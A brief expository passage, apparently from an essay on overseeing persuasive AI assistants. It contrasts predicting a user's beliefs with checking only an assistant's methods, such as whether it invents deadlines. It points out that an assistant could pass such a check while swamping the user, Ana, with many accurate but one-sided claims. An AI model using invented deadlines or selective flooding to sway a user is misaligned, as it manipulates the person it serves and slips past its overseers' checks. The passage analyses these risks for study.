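Instead of building an explicit predictor of beliefs, a company could check only its assistant's methods, for example whether it invents deadlines. A manipulator could not use such a check to rank messages by their effect on Ana. But the check would also miss some of the most effective persuasion now known, because an assistant could pass it while overwhelming her with dozens of accurate claims that all favour switching.
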